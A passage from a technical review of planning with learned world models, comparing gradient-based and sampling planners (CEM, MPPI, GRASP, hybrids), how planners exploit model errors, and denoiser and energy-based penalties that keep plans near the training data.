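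Both papers train policies by averaging over random trajectories, whereas a gradient planner usually backpropagates through one deterministic rollout. Its gradient has no variance between samples, but the planner descends the same bumpy loss surface and can get stuck in a shallow local minimum.

The curse of chaos is therefore another explanation for failed searches. Metz and colleagues differentiated the same simulator in which their walking robot ran, so there was no model error to exploit. Parmas and colleagues used a learned model, but the exploding variance came entirely from within that model and would also have occurred in an exact model with the same sensitivity.

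In *PIPPS*, Parmas and colleagues made the model ignore its own uncertainty, which should make it easier for policies to exploit the model's errors, as adversarial plans do. Policies still succeeded on 93% of the cart-pole runs, compared with 99% before. The researchers suspect that the type of model, a Gaussian process, protected the policies. It predicts no change in the state where it has no data, so a policy gains nothing by going there. A neural network has no such default and may predict anything far from its training data, including that the policy reaches the goal.

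### Learned models with useful gradients

More recent work has found that gradients through a learned model can be very effective for search. *Learned Differentiable Physics for Planning with and Designing Deformable-manipulation Tools* (2026) describes a test with a model of dough. The target was a shape the model had produced from a known action of 48 numbers, and each planner started from a perturbed version of that action. Gradient descent reduced the average error from 4.97 mm to 1.35 mm, while CEM reduced it to 3.37 mm in the same time. CEM completed only a couple of updates because each one needed 64 rollouts. The test measured only search, since the model was known to be able to reach the target exactly and the plans did not have to work on real dough.

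Contacts remain difficult for gradient methods. *PWM* (2025) notes that these methods have lower variance but fail to handle discontinuities, such as the moment when a pusher first touches a block. Just before contact, a small change in the push has no effect on the block, so the true derivative is zero. A neural network tends to smooth out such a jump, which gives the planner a slope to follow. This makes the search easier, but the network's predictions are wrong in the smoothed region.

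Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, change the features to make the search easier. They train the encoder and the predictor together and penalize bends in the path through feature space. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between consecutive frame-to-frame changes in the features.

They justify this with the same linear model. Suppose A differs from the identity matrix by at most ε. The condition number of the planning problem, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest nonzero curvature of the cost, is then at most

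κ(B)² × ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2(H−1))

where κ(B) is the condition number of B. Gradient descent needs more steps as this ratio grows. With κ(B) = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 5 for a horizon of 5 but about 15,000 for a horizon of 25. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the second figure to 2.6.

With straightened features, a simple gradient planner's success rose by 20–60% in open loop and by 20–30% with replanning. Most of the gain probably came from fewer failed searches, which are the subject of the theory. But the training changed the encoder, the predictor and the meaning of the predicted cost at once, so better predictions may have contributed too. Agrawal and colleagues also smooth the planning problem, but they do it by training the model on adversarially perturbed trajectories.

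Despite these improvements, *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) still cites the worse performance of gradient-based planners as a reason for the work.

### Brittle state Jacobians

Psenka and colleagues also describe a flaw that appears even in single-step predictions. They took a state s far from the goal g, fixed the action at zero, and changed the state to reduce ‖f(s, 0) − g‖². One small gradient step produced a state very close to the original, from which the model predicted reaching the goal in one time step with no action. The method is the same as in adversarial attacks on image classifiers, but it alters a state instead of an image. They give three examples but do not measure how often the attack works.

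A toy model shows how a well-trained network can have this flaw. The state is two numbers, x and y, and y is zero throughout the training data. A model that predicts the next x as x + a + 100y, where a is the action, fits the data as well as one that predicts x + a, because the coefficient of y has no effect when y is zero. If x and a are both zero, changing y from 0 to 0.01 changes the predicted next x from 0 to 1.

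*Gradient-based planning for world models at longer horizons*, a later article by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), explains the flaw by describing real states as lying on a thin surface within the space of all possible feature values. Training controls how the model responds to changes along this surface but not to changes that leave it, and its response to those can be extremely steep.

The article estimates that the surface has at most one more dimension than the action space, apart from any image augmentations. That looks too low, because a PushT action has two components, but describing the scene takes at least five numbers, two for the pusher's position and three for the block's pose. The argument still holds with a higher estimate, because a DINO-WM state has about 75,000 numbers, which leaves a great many directions that training never controls.

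An ordinary gradient planner chooses only actions, so it cannot edit a state directly. Psenka and colleagues note that it can still encounter the flaw if an early action makes the model predict a state slightly off the surface. In the toy model, this would be an action for which the model predicts y = 0.01. The gradient for that action contains the factor 100, so the planner would find it quickly and produce an adversarial plan. The derivative would be correct for the model, but the model's prediction would be wrong, and a sampling planner that tried the same action would get the same false cost. Psenka and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens in full rollouts.

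### Collocation

The flaw is much more serious for planners that choose the states as well as the actions. Control engineers call this approach collocation. Instead of computing s₁, s₂ and so on from a rollout, the planner treats them as free variables and penalises any disagreement with the model:

L = Σₜ ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

The first state is fixed at s₀ and the last at g, and the sum runs over all H steps. If L reaches zero, every state follows from the one before it, so the actions lead to the goal in the model.

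Collocation was designed to avoid long products of Jacobians. Each term involves only neighbouring states, so the gradient contains no such product, and the computer can evaluate all the steps in parallel. The states may also pass through impossible configurations during the search, such as the inside of a wall, on the way to a feasible path. For the linear model, Psenka and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of L is at most 6(1 + ‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) for any horizon, so large step sizes remain stable. The proof gives no lower bound on the smallest curvature, so it does not guarantee fast convergence.

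A brittle model undermines the method. Suppose the toy model always predicts y = 0, and the planner has a start of (0, 0), a goal of (1, 0) and a horizon of two. The planner can leave both actions at zero and set s₁ to (0, 0.01). The first step then disagrees with the model by 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the loss. From s₁ the model predicts the goal exactly, so the second step adds nothing. The loss is almost zero, but the search has failed, because a rollout of the plan from s₀ stays at the start. Unlike an adversarial plan, this plan also fails in the model, so a single model rollout is enough to detect the failure.

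LatCo, which Rybkin and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies collocation to latent world models. Psenka and colleagues adapted it as a baseline. On PushT, it solved 67.4% of problems at a horizon of 10 and 35.4% at a horizon of 30, while plain gradient descent solved 99.2% and 69.0%. But on PointMaze, LatCo solved at least 99% at every horizon up to 30. Both tasks used features from the same kind of encoder, so high-dimensional states alone don't explain LatCo's failures on PushT.

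### Why a loss cannot simply ignore the state Jacobian

A natural remedy is to find a loss that doesn't involve the brittle derivatives. Psenka and colleagues prove that this is impossible without giving something up. No differentiable loss over states and actions can have both of these properties for every model:

1. Its minimizers are exactly the feasible trajectories, those with sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) at every step.
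2. Its gradient with respect to the states does not depend on the model's state Jacobian.

The proof uses a horizon of two, with s₀ and the goal fixed. The loss may depend on s₁, on the two actions, and on the two predictions y₀ = f(s₀, a₀) and y₁ = f(s₁, a₁). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to s₁ is

∂L/∂s₁ + A₁ᵀ ∂L/∂y₁

where ∂L/∂s₁ covers only the direct dependence on s₁. Two models can make the same predictions at these points and still have different Jacobians A₁. If the gradient has to be the same for both, ∂L/∂y₁ must be zero everywhere, which means that the loss ignores the second prediction. But then it can't distinguish a model in which s₁ leads to the goal from one in which it doesn't, so its minimizers can't be the feasible trajectories of both.

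### How GRASP works

GRASP, the planner that Psenka and colleagues propose, gives up the first property. It is a collocation method that computes f(sₜ, aₜ) as usual but treats sₜ as a constant during backpropagation. Writing s̄ₜ for a state treated this way, its loss is

L = Σₜ ‖f(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + γ Σₜ ‖f(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − g‖²

Only the model's derivatives with respect to the actions remain. Psenka and colleagues trust these more because actions have few dimensions and the training data covers them densely.

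Stopping the gradients cuts the states off from the goal, because each state is then pulled only towards the prediction from the state before it. Without the second sum, the planner could leave all the states near the start and rely on the last action to cover the whole distance. The second sum pulls every prediction towards the goal, and the weight γ sets how strongly.

This makes the planner greedy. For the linear model without noise, Psenka and colleagues note that the method converges to a plan in which each step simply heads for the goal. In PushT the pusher often has to move away first, to get behind the block. GRASP therefore adds noise and occasional steps with the full gradient:

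1. Place the states along a noisy straight line from s₀ to g, and set the actions to zero.
2. Compute all the predictions in parallel, then update the states and actions to reduce L.
3. Add random noise to the states, but not to the actions.
4. After every 100 such updates, replace the states with a rollout from s₀ and take 25 ordinary gradient steps on ‖s_H − g‖².
5. After a fixed number of iterations, return the actions.

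With the actions held fixed, the noise spreads each state in a normal distribution around the model's prediction, with variance σ²/(4η(1 − η)) in each coordinate, where σ is the noise level and η is the step size. This lets the planner explore different states while keeping each one near a state that is reachable in one step according to the model.

### Results on PushT

Psenka and colleagues tested GRASP on 500 PushT problems for each horizon, using models trained the same way as DINO-WM. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the median time for a successful search.

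| Planner | Horizon 40 | Horizon 60 | Horizon 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 61.4% (35 s) | 7.2% (83 s) | 2.8% (132 s) |
| Plain gradient descent | 51.0% (18 s) | 16.4% (147 s) | 6.4% (161 s) |
| LatCo | 15.0% (598 s) | 2.0% (232 s) | 0% |
| GRASP | 59.0% (8.5 s) | 26.2% (49 s) | 10.4% (59 s) |

At a horizon of 40, the difference in success rate between CEM and GRASP could be due to chance, but GRASP is four times as fast. At a horizon of 80, GRASP solves the most problems, though only about one in ten.

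Plain gradient descent does worse than CEM at a horizon of 40 and better from 50 onwards. This counts against the idea that long products of Jacobians ruin gradient planning, since a longer horizon should then hurt gradient descent most. However, the horizons appear to count environment actions, and the model predicts five at a time, so a horizon of 80 involves a product of only 15 state Jacobians. If each stretched the gradient by a factor of 1.5, together they would stretch it about 440 times. Meanwhile, CEM has to search over 160 numbers at that horizon.

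In ablations at a horizon of 40, GRASP solves 59.0% of the problems with the state gradients stopped and 46.6% with them flowing, so brittle state gradients hurt this planner. Removing the noise lowers success to 54.8%, and removing the periodic full-gradient steps lowers it to 1.6%.

That last number is a problem for the argument behind the method. The full-gradient steps backpropagate through the entire rollout, including every state Jacobian that the rest of the algorithm avoids. Psenka and colleagues acknowledge that the method uses stopped gradients to explore a smoother landscape and full gradients to refine the plan in a "sharp but brittle" one. But if state gradients were simply misleading, removing them altogether should not have made the method fail.

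Stopping gradients through the model also doesn't raise the success rate much over a well-tuned ordinary planner at this horizon. Psenka and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent with various kinds of noise, and the best version succeeded 55.8% of the time (± 4.4 points). GRASP has clearer advantages in speed and in results at longer horizons.

*GRASP* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026), the ICML poster, adds a variant that takes its periodic steps with CEM instead of gradients. The poster reports that this variant solved 46% of PushT problems with LeWM, a world model that learns its encoder from scratch, compared with 22% for CEM alone and 26% for plain gradient descent. So GRASP can work without the full gradient, as long as another method regularly improves the plan on complete rollouts.

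### Success inside the model

The preprint states that all its metrics measure "task success under the learned world model". Taken literally, this means the plans were evaluated in the same model used to optimise them. An adversarial plan would then count as a success, so the results can show that GRASP searches better, but not that it produces fewer adversarial plans. The ICML poster repeats the PushT numbers, but neither it nor the conference abstract of *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* specifies where success was measured.

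The Wall results favour the literal reading of the sentence, though it could be a loose way of describing plans made with the model and executed in the simulator. Psenka and colleagues report that CEM solved 100% of Wall problems at horizons of 20 and 30 without replanning. In the simulator, with 25-action plans, Zhou and colleagues measured 74% for CEM, and Tian and colleagues found that only 39% of its final plans reached the goal. Differences in training or tuning could explain some of this gap, but they are unlikely to explain a perfect score.

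The measure may be less misleading on PushT. When Tian and colleagues executed CEM's plan after every iteration, the final plan solved all 46 problems that any earlier plan had solved. However, they used a horizon of 25 and tested no gradient planner. At longer horizons the model has more steps where it can go wrong, and the comparison between plain gradient descent and GRASP depends on how many of each planner's successes are real.

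Wall is also a counterexample to the claim that action gradients are trustworthy. In the model that Tian and colleagues examined, the faulty position labels make the action Jacobian wrong by a factor of two for the agent's position, even though actions have few dimensions and the data covers them well. A planner that stopped every state gradient would still choose actions that are too large.

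## The view that sampling planners are safer

CEM and MPPI often have higher success rates than gradient planners, but only a few experiments show whether this is because the sampling planners find fewer adversarial plans or because they search better.

### Why people plan by sampling

*Low Frequency Sampling in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2024) points out that sampling planners accept any model and any cost because they need no derivatives. The cost can include a fixed collision penalty, even though such a penalty has no useful gradient. *DRPA-MPPI* (2025), a paper on robot navigation over unstructured ground, notes that the rollouts don't depend on one another, so a GPU can compute them in parallel.

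Sampling can also escape local minima. If a plan runs into a wall, for example, a wide batch of samples may include one that goes through the door.

*A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) argues that MPPI has further advantages over CEM, because weighting all the samples gives smoother updates and better exploration than a hard cut-off. However, its own planner selects the best samples first and weights only those, so it is a mixture of MPPI and CEM.

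### Averaging over a false dip

The main argument that sampling protects against model errors is that it averages over them. Suppose a plan is a single number a with predicted cost C(a), and the planner adds random noise ε to its current plan μ. The averaged cost is

C̄(μ) = E[C(μ + ε)]

where E stands for the average over the noise. Now suppose the model's error creates a false dip in the cost, 10 deep and 0.02 wide, and μ lies at its centre. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 1.6% of the samples land in the dip. The averaged cost is therefore lower by only 10 × 0.016, or about 0.16, and a real improvement of 0.2 elsewhere would outweigh it.

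Gradient descent uses the cost at a single point. If an update lands on the sloping edge of the dip, further small steps can take the plan to the bottom, where the predicted cost is too low by the full 10.

As Parmas and colleagues did with policies, the planner can estimate the slope of the averaged cost without differentiating the model. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, it is

dC̄/dμ = E[C(μ + ε) ε] / σ²

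which contains only sampled costs. The estimate is noisy, but *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control* (2022) notes that the noise shrinks as the number of samples grows. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that MPPI with a fixed noise distribution is itself a form of gradient descent on a smoothed objective. MPPI and a gradient planner therefore differ in the surface they descend and in how they estimate its slope.

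### Where the averaging fails

Averaging over noisy samples doesn't remove a model error that covers a wide region. If the false dip in cost is 2 wide instead of 0.02, about 95% of the samples land in it and the averaged cost drops by 9.5. This happened with the faulty Wall model, where every sample near a plan had a similar error and CEM exploited those errors.

MPPI also doesn't minimise the plain average. *Learning to Optimize in Model Predictive Control* gives its objective, which in units of cost is

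−λ log E[exp(−C/λ)]

*Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* (2022) calls this objective "risk-seeking", since a few rollouts with very low cost can outweigh many ordinary ones. The table shows how much a dip of depth 10 lowers each objective when the plan is at the dip's centre and λ = 1.

| Width of dip | Standard deviation of noise | Drop in plain average | Drop in MPPI's objective |
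|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 5.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

In the first row, the 1.6% of samples that land in the dip get 99.7% of MPPI's weight. A temperature of 100 would reduce the drop to 0.17, but MPPI would then barely respond to real differences of a few units. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) compares the two kinds of smoothing on a function with a narrow global minimum and a wide local one. Plain averaging gives the two minima similar importance, while MPPI's smoothing widens the global minimum until it almost absorbs the local one. This helps when the cost is accurate, but in a learned model the narrow, deep minimum may be an error.

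CEM ranks its samples, so the depth of the dip has little effect. With 300 samples, about five land in the dip, and all of them become elites. Each refit then narrows the distribution, which is why the second and third rows of the table matter. If the cost is flat everywhere else and the mean stays over the dip, all 30 elites come from the dip by about the eleventh iteration.

Sampling is much safer when an error is narrow in many dimensions. If the error is a dip 0.02 wide in each of three numbers, a sample lands in it about four times in a million, and a search with 9,000 such samples misses it 96% of the time. With the 50 numbers of a PushT plan, the search would practically never find it. Random noise rarely hits the pockets in which Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial images for the same reason. A gradient planner would usually miss such an isolated dip too, but it can reach a dip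 by following a slope that starts further away.

### The model-simulator gap on PointMaze

The most direct evidence that sampling planners are safer comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who compared the cost predicted by the model with the true cost in the simulator while planning on 50 unseen PointMaze trajectories. With gradient descent, the predicted cost fell but the true cost did not, so the gap between them grew during the search. With CEM, the two costs fell together and the gap stayed near zero.

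One proposed explanation is that gradient descent either reaches unfamiliar states or settles in local minima with a large gap. CEM can only move its mean to an average of plans it has already sampled. With the experiments' step size of 0.2 and 100 updates, Adam can shift each number in the plan by about 20, while the starting actions have a standard deviation of 1. The difference may therefore come from how far each planner moves, and a gradient planner kept near its starting actions might have a much smaller gap.

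PointMaze also suits CEM because its training data consists of random actions, which resemble CEM's first samples. An average gap near zero doesn't rule out individual adversarial plans, because plans that turn out better than predicted can offset them in the average.

### Ranking plans and improving them

A planner that chooses among given plans needs a model that ranks them roughly correctly, while one that improves a plan by gradient descent also needs the predicted cost to slope in the right direction. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. They used a hierarchy of latent world models in which the upper levels set subgoals for the lower ones. They saved the simulator's exact state so they could execute different plans from the same starting point.

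At 720 such states, the first ten gradient updates reduced the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 updates the true error was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The average gap between the two nearly doubled over the search, from 8.6 to 16.7.

They then took 300 states and executed eight plans from each of three sources: separate gradient searches, recorded actions from similar states, and a network trained on the recordings to propose plans for a given goal.

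| Source of the eight plans | Model picks the best one | True error of its pick | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

A random pick would be right 12.5% of the time, so the model couldn't rank the plans that gradient search had produced. This may be partly because the plans were all about equally good, but that can't explain their gap, which was about 14 times as large as for the proposed plans. The model was best at ranking the recorded actions, but those weren't made for the current goal, so even its pick ended far from it.

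When Liu and colleagues used the model to choose among 100 proposed plans without any gradient updates, the true error was 20.2, lower than for any length of gradient search they tried. This supports sampling sensible plans once and picking the best. It is weaker support for CEM, which these tests didn't include and which repeatedly moves its samples towards plans that score well under the model.

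### The cost of sampling

A sampling planner gets only the cost of each rollout, while a gradient planner uses a backward pass to get the derivative of the cost with respect to every number in the plan. Bharadhwaj, Xie and Shkurti (2020) use this difference in *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* to explain why the cross-entropy method (CEM), a sampling planner, struggles with high-dimensional actions. They tested CEM on moving a mass past an obstacle in a space with 2 to 20 dimensions. The planner used the exact equations, so there were no model errors to exploit. With 20 sampled plans per iteration and ten iterations, CEM's reward fell significantly as the number of dimensions grew.

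Current systems compensate by sampling many plans. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses CEM for simulated kitchen tasks such as pushing an object across a counter. It samples 1,024 plans per iteration, with 15 iterations for the first plan and 10 for each later one, and divides the samples among several GPUs. Because it replans after every action, each action requires more than 10,000 rollouts, even though the planner chooses only three numbers per step in most of the tasks.

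Agrawal and colleagues measured planning time on PushT using a single A100 GPU, varying the number of gradient updates and CEM samples. Gradient planning took from seconds to a couple of minutes, and CEM took from a few minutes to more than half an hour.

They also planned whole-body human movements from real recordings. Each action has 48 components, so a plan of 16 actions contains 768 numbers. At the longest horizon, CEM ended further from the target pose than gradient descent with the same model. But CEM had only 1,280 rollouts for this task, compared with 9,000 in the simulated ones, so a larger budget might have narrowed the difference.

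*An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* notes that with very many samples, MPPI's update becomes almost deterministic, which makes it more likely to get stuck in a local minimum. *Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) reports that MPPI is also sensitive to its temperature and noise distribution, and trains a network offline to choose both.

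### Hybrid planners

Bharadhwaj and colleagues found the opposite weakness in gradient descent. When they added several hard obstacles to their test, it got stuck among them. Their hybrid planner, Grad+CEM, therefore takes a gradient step on every sampled plan before each CEM refit:

1. Sample a batch of plans.
2. Improve each plan with one gradient step.
3. Refit the distribution to the best plans.
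4. Keep those plans and replace the others with new samples.
5. Repeat from step 2, and return the best plan after a fixed number of iterations.

The hybrid handled both the obstacles and the high dimensions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues then put it into PlaNet, a system that learns a latent world model from images and normally plans with CEM. Rewards improved significantly on only two of six control tasks, Pendulum and Half-cheetah. They left the problem of planners exploiting model errors to future work.

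Taking gradient steps on every sampled plan requires a lot of computation, so *CEM-GD* (Huang, Lale and colleagues, 2021) refines only the best one. Its planner samples 15,000 plans at the first time step to find a good region. At each later step, it samples 50 plans around the previous solution and improves the best with ten gradient updates. On Half-cheetah and a task in which a humanoid stands up, the planner achieved higher rewards than CEM with 5,000 samples per step. It reduced computing time by only about 25%, probably because the gradient updates have to run one after another and each may try up to eight step sizes.

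In *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023), CEM-GD succeeded 87% of the time and L-BFGS, a gradient method that also estimates curvature, succeeded 48% of the time. Both used gradients through the model, so the difference suggests that a good starting plan matters a lot.

Another comparison from 2023 was more favourable to pure gradient planning. *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* replaced CEM in PlaNet with gradient descent and trained both versions for 100,000 environment steps. The gradient version had a higher average score on four of five tasks, most clearly on Reacher, with 663 against 82. On Walker and Cheetah the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and CEM scored higher on Cartpole, with 563 against 470. Each planner collected its own training data, so the two versions learned different models. According to the paper, local minima remain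 a problem, and trained policies overtake the gradient planner when they have enough data.

### Which planners succeed on which tasks

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest recent comparison, covering CEM, Adam, plain gradient descent and Nevergrad, a library that automatically chose a version of CMA-ES. The table shows the results with DINO-WM. The last row is a score for how closely the planned actions match those of a real robot arm, and the other rows are success rates in percent.

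| Task | CEM | Nevergrad | Adam | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 81.6 | 54.2 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Wall | 64.1 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PushT | 66.0 | 47.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Metaworld, reach | 44.8 | 28.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Metaworld, reach past a wall | 35.1 | 27.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Robocasa, reach | 19.1 | 25.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Robocasa, place | 21.7 | 27.1 | 21.5 | 21.9 |
| Real robot arm (score) | 39.4 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

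Terver and colleagues conclude that CEM is the best choice overall. They attribute the gradient planners' success on Metaworld to its smooth cost function, since the arm can usually reach the goal by moving straight towards it. In the mazes and on PushT, the agent often has to move away from the goal first, and gradient descent gets stuck. The advantage on Metaworld doesn't always hold, however. With the study's best model, CEM scored 58.2% on the reaching task and Adam 55.3%.

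In the Wall task, the gradient planner typically ran into the wall without finding the door, or moved to the edge of the image when it started near the edge. Terver and colleagues describe the second case as a local minimum of the predicted cost. Both look like failed searches rather than adversarial plans, so the ranking is mainly evidence that CEM searches better on these tasks.

The ranking also depends heavily on the protocol. Using the same kind of model, Agrawal and colleagues' gradient planner solved 80% of Wall problems, and CEM solved 82%. Their agent replanned up to ten times, and the planner counted the distance to the goal at every predicted state. Terver and colleagues' agent carried out a single 30-action plan on Wall, and the planner counted only the final distance. They also used a step size of 1, while Agrawal and colleagues used 0.2. The gradient planner's success rate differed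 by 80 percentage points between the two studies, and CEM's differed by only 18.

Before Agrawal and colleagues retrained the model, CEM still outperformed the gradient planner on the other tasks they scored by success rate. It solved 92% of problems on both PushT and PointMaze, compared with 76% and 68% for the gradient planner. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, CEM solved 66% and the gradient planner 42%.

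A gradient planner can beat MPPI when it starts from a good plan. Spieler and Behnke take five plans from a trained policy, improve each with one gradient step, and execute the first action of the best one. They also penalise uncertain predictions, although removing this penalty from the fully trained system changed the results little on most of the tasks they checked. With a horizon of three, the planner evaluates the model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 for MPPI.

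Spieler and Behnke tested the gradient planner in two systems that normally plan with MPPI, across 24 control tasks. In BMPC, which trains its policy to imitate the planner, the gradient planner raised the average normalised score by 20.5%. In TD-MPC2, whose policy is much weaker, MPPI remained better, averaging 657 against 433 on the DeepMind Control tasks. They attribute MPPI's advantage there to the greater variety of its samples.

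The gradient-based planner saved little time on a simple task. It took 18.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 18.8 for MPPI in BMPC, because a graphics processor can evaluate MPPI's samples in parallel. The policy's starting plans mattered far more. When Spieler and Behnke replaced them with 512 random plans, each refined by five gradient updates, the score on a humanoid running task fell from 531 to 7.

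## Denoisers and energy functions that keep plans near the data

A gradient planner does better when it starts from a sensible plan, but nothing in the predicted cost keeps the search near that plan. One remedy is to add a penalty for plans unlike the training data, on which the model is more likely to be wrong. Boney and colleagues tested this penalty on the reactor and on Half-cheetah, where plans optimized without it had failed.

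### The penalized objective

Their planner maximises the predicted return G, the sum of predicted rewards over the horizon. They add a term for how probable the trajectory is:

G_reg = G + α log p(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)

Here p is the probability density of trajectories in the model's training data, and α sets how strongly unfamiliar trajectories are penalized. The planner may still choose a novel plan if its predicted return is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

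The density of a whole trajectory is hard to estimate. A Half-cheetah plan has 30 steps, each with 19 measurements and 6 torques, which makes 750 numbers. Boney and colleagues therefore cut the trajectory into short windows x₀, x₁ and so on, each containing one or more consecutive state-action pairs, and add up their log-probabilities:

G_reg = G + α Σₜ log p(xₜ)

This sum ignores how the windows fit together, so it is not the true log-probability of the trajectory. That is partly an advantage, because the planner can join familiar pieces into a plan that never occurred in the data.

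Any density model could supply p. Boney and colleagues tried a single normal distribution that was fitted to past states and actions and treated each number as independent. On Half-cheetah it helped for the first few episodes, but it fitted the data poorly and kept leading the planner to a bad local optimum. Their main method uses a denoising autoencoder instead.

### What a denoiser learns

A denoising autoencoder is a network that learns to remove noise. Training takes a window x from the data, adds normally distributed noise with variance σ² to every number to get y, and adjusts the network D so that D(y) is close to x in squared error. The best possible answer is the average of all the clean windows that could have produced y, weighted by their probability:

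D(y) = E[x | y]

This average is closely related to the score function, the gradient of the log-probability. Let p_σ be the density of the noisy windows, and N(y; x, σ²) the density of y when the clean window is x. Then

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) dx

Differentiating the normal density with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ², so

∇p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) (x − y)/σ² dx = p_σ(y) (E[x | y] − y)/σ²

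Dividing by p_σ(y) turns the left side into the gradient of log p_σ(y), and rearranging gives

D(y) = y + σ² ∇log p_σ(y)

The denoising residual D(y) − y therefore points in the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. The network learns this direction without estimating the density.

Suppose the training actions for the motor with the saturating command are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The second gradient step had raised one action to 0.77. The best denoiser maps 0.77 to about 0.47, so the residual of −0.30 pulls the action back into the range. For an action of 0.3, the residual is only about −0.006. The real motor is too weak to reach the goal in two steps, so no penalty can make the plan succeed. But a strong enough penalty would keep the actions where the model is accurate, so the predicted cost would stay close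 to the true cost.

### How the penalty changes the actions

The planner needs the gradient of G_reg with respect to each action aᵢ. By the chain rule, with the factor 1/σ² absorbed into α, this is

∂G_reg/∂aᵢ = ∂G/∂aᵢ + α Σₜ (∂xₜ/∂aᵢ)ᵀ (D(xₜ) − xₜ)

An action affects this sum in two ways. It is part of its own window, so the residual gives it a direct gradient if the action is unusual for that state. It also changes the later predicted states, so the residuals of those states give it a gradient through the world model. This second gradient can explode or vanish, like the gradient of the return.

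In code, the planner subtracts α‖D(xₜ) − xₜ‖² from the return and treats D(xₜ) as a constant during backpropagation, so the penalty moves each window towards its denoised version. Boney and colleagues found no benefit from treating D(xₜ) as a constant, so their experiments also differentiated through the denoiser. The two versions can behave very differently in the regions between clusters of data.

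### Results on the reactor and Half-cheetah

The reactor's denoiser worked on five-step windows, each covering half an hour of operation. When Boney and colleagues repeated their earlier search with the penalty added, the simulated reactor followed the model's prediction closely and reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the conventional controllers. The training data contained only those controllers' behaviour, so the penalty did not simply make the planner copy the data, although this result comes from a single plan for a single task.

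On Half-cheetah, they added the penalty to planning with the three pretrained models. Each model was already an ensemble, a group of networks whose varied predictions give some protection against any one network's errors.

| Planner | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 2,865 |
| CEM with penalty | 12,967 | 3,216 |
| Adam | failed | – |
| Adam with penalty | 12,796 | 2,716 |

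The penalty clearly improved Adam's results, but the gain for CEM is much less certain. That gain is about 2,000 points, which is less than one standard deviation. Each average comes from three models tested on five episodes each. If all 15 runs were independent, the gain would be about 1.8 standard errors. But runs that share a model are not independent, and the paper doesn't give the per-model results that would allow a fairer comparison.

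Boney and colleagues also trained agents from scratch, using a single network as the world model. With the penalty, the agents learned to run in Half-cheetah and to walk in the four-legged Ant task within a couple of episodes. Part of this speed came from training the world model for longer after each episode, with at least 100 passes through the data instead of five. Without the penalty, a single network trained this way did almost as well on Half-cheetah as the ensemble method, but adding the penalty improved learning further.

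The penalty weight α also needed careful tuning. It ranged from 0.001 on Cartpole to 2 on Half-cheetah, and Boney and colleagues list it among the most important settings, along with the noise level and Adam's step size.

### Why sampling planners need an energy

CEM ranks whole plans, so it needs their relative probabilities. The denoising residual gives only the slope of the log-probability, and its squared length, which CEM used in the table above, measures how steep that slope is. The slope is zero at both local maxima and local minima, so its steepness can't distinguish between them.

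Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, showed this with a denoiser trained on points along a spiral. The residual was close to zero on the spiral, as it should be, but it was also close to zero halfway between two of the spiral's arms, where there was no data. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, concludes that "we cannot equate low reconstruction error with high estimated probability".

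Suppose half the drivers in a training set pass an obstacle three metres to the left and half pass it three metres to the right. With noise added, their positions form two bell curves centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The density at 0, where the obstacle stands, is about 45 times lower than at the peaks, but the residual there is exactly zero because the pulls toward the two peaks cancel. A zero residual marks a plan as familiar, so CEM would not penalize driving into the obstacle.

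A gradient planner that differentiates the whole squared residual has the same problem. Within about 0.6 metres of the middle, reducing the residual moves the car towards the obstacle. If the planner instead treats the denoised position as a constant, reducing the residual moves the car away from the middle, towards the nearer hump.

Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, therefore replaced the residual with an energy function. An energy E is a single number that is low for probable inputs, defined by

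p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is usually impossible to compute, but it is the same for every input and so doesn't affect the ranking. In the driving example, the energy at the obstacle is about 3.8 higher than at the humps, the logarithm of 45. The new objective is

G_reg = G − α Σₜ E(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

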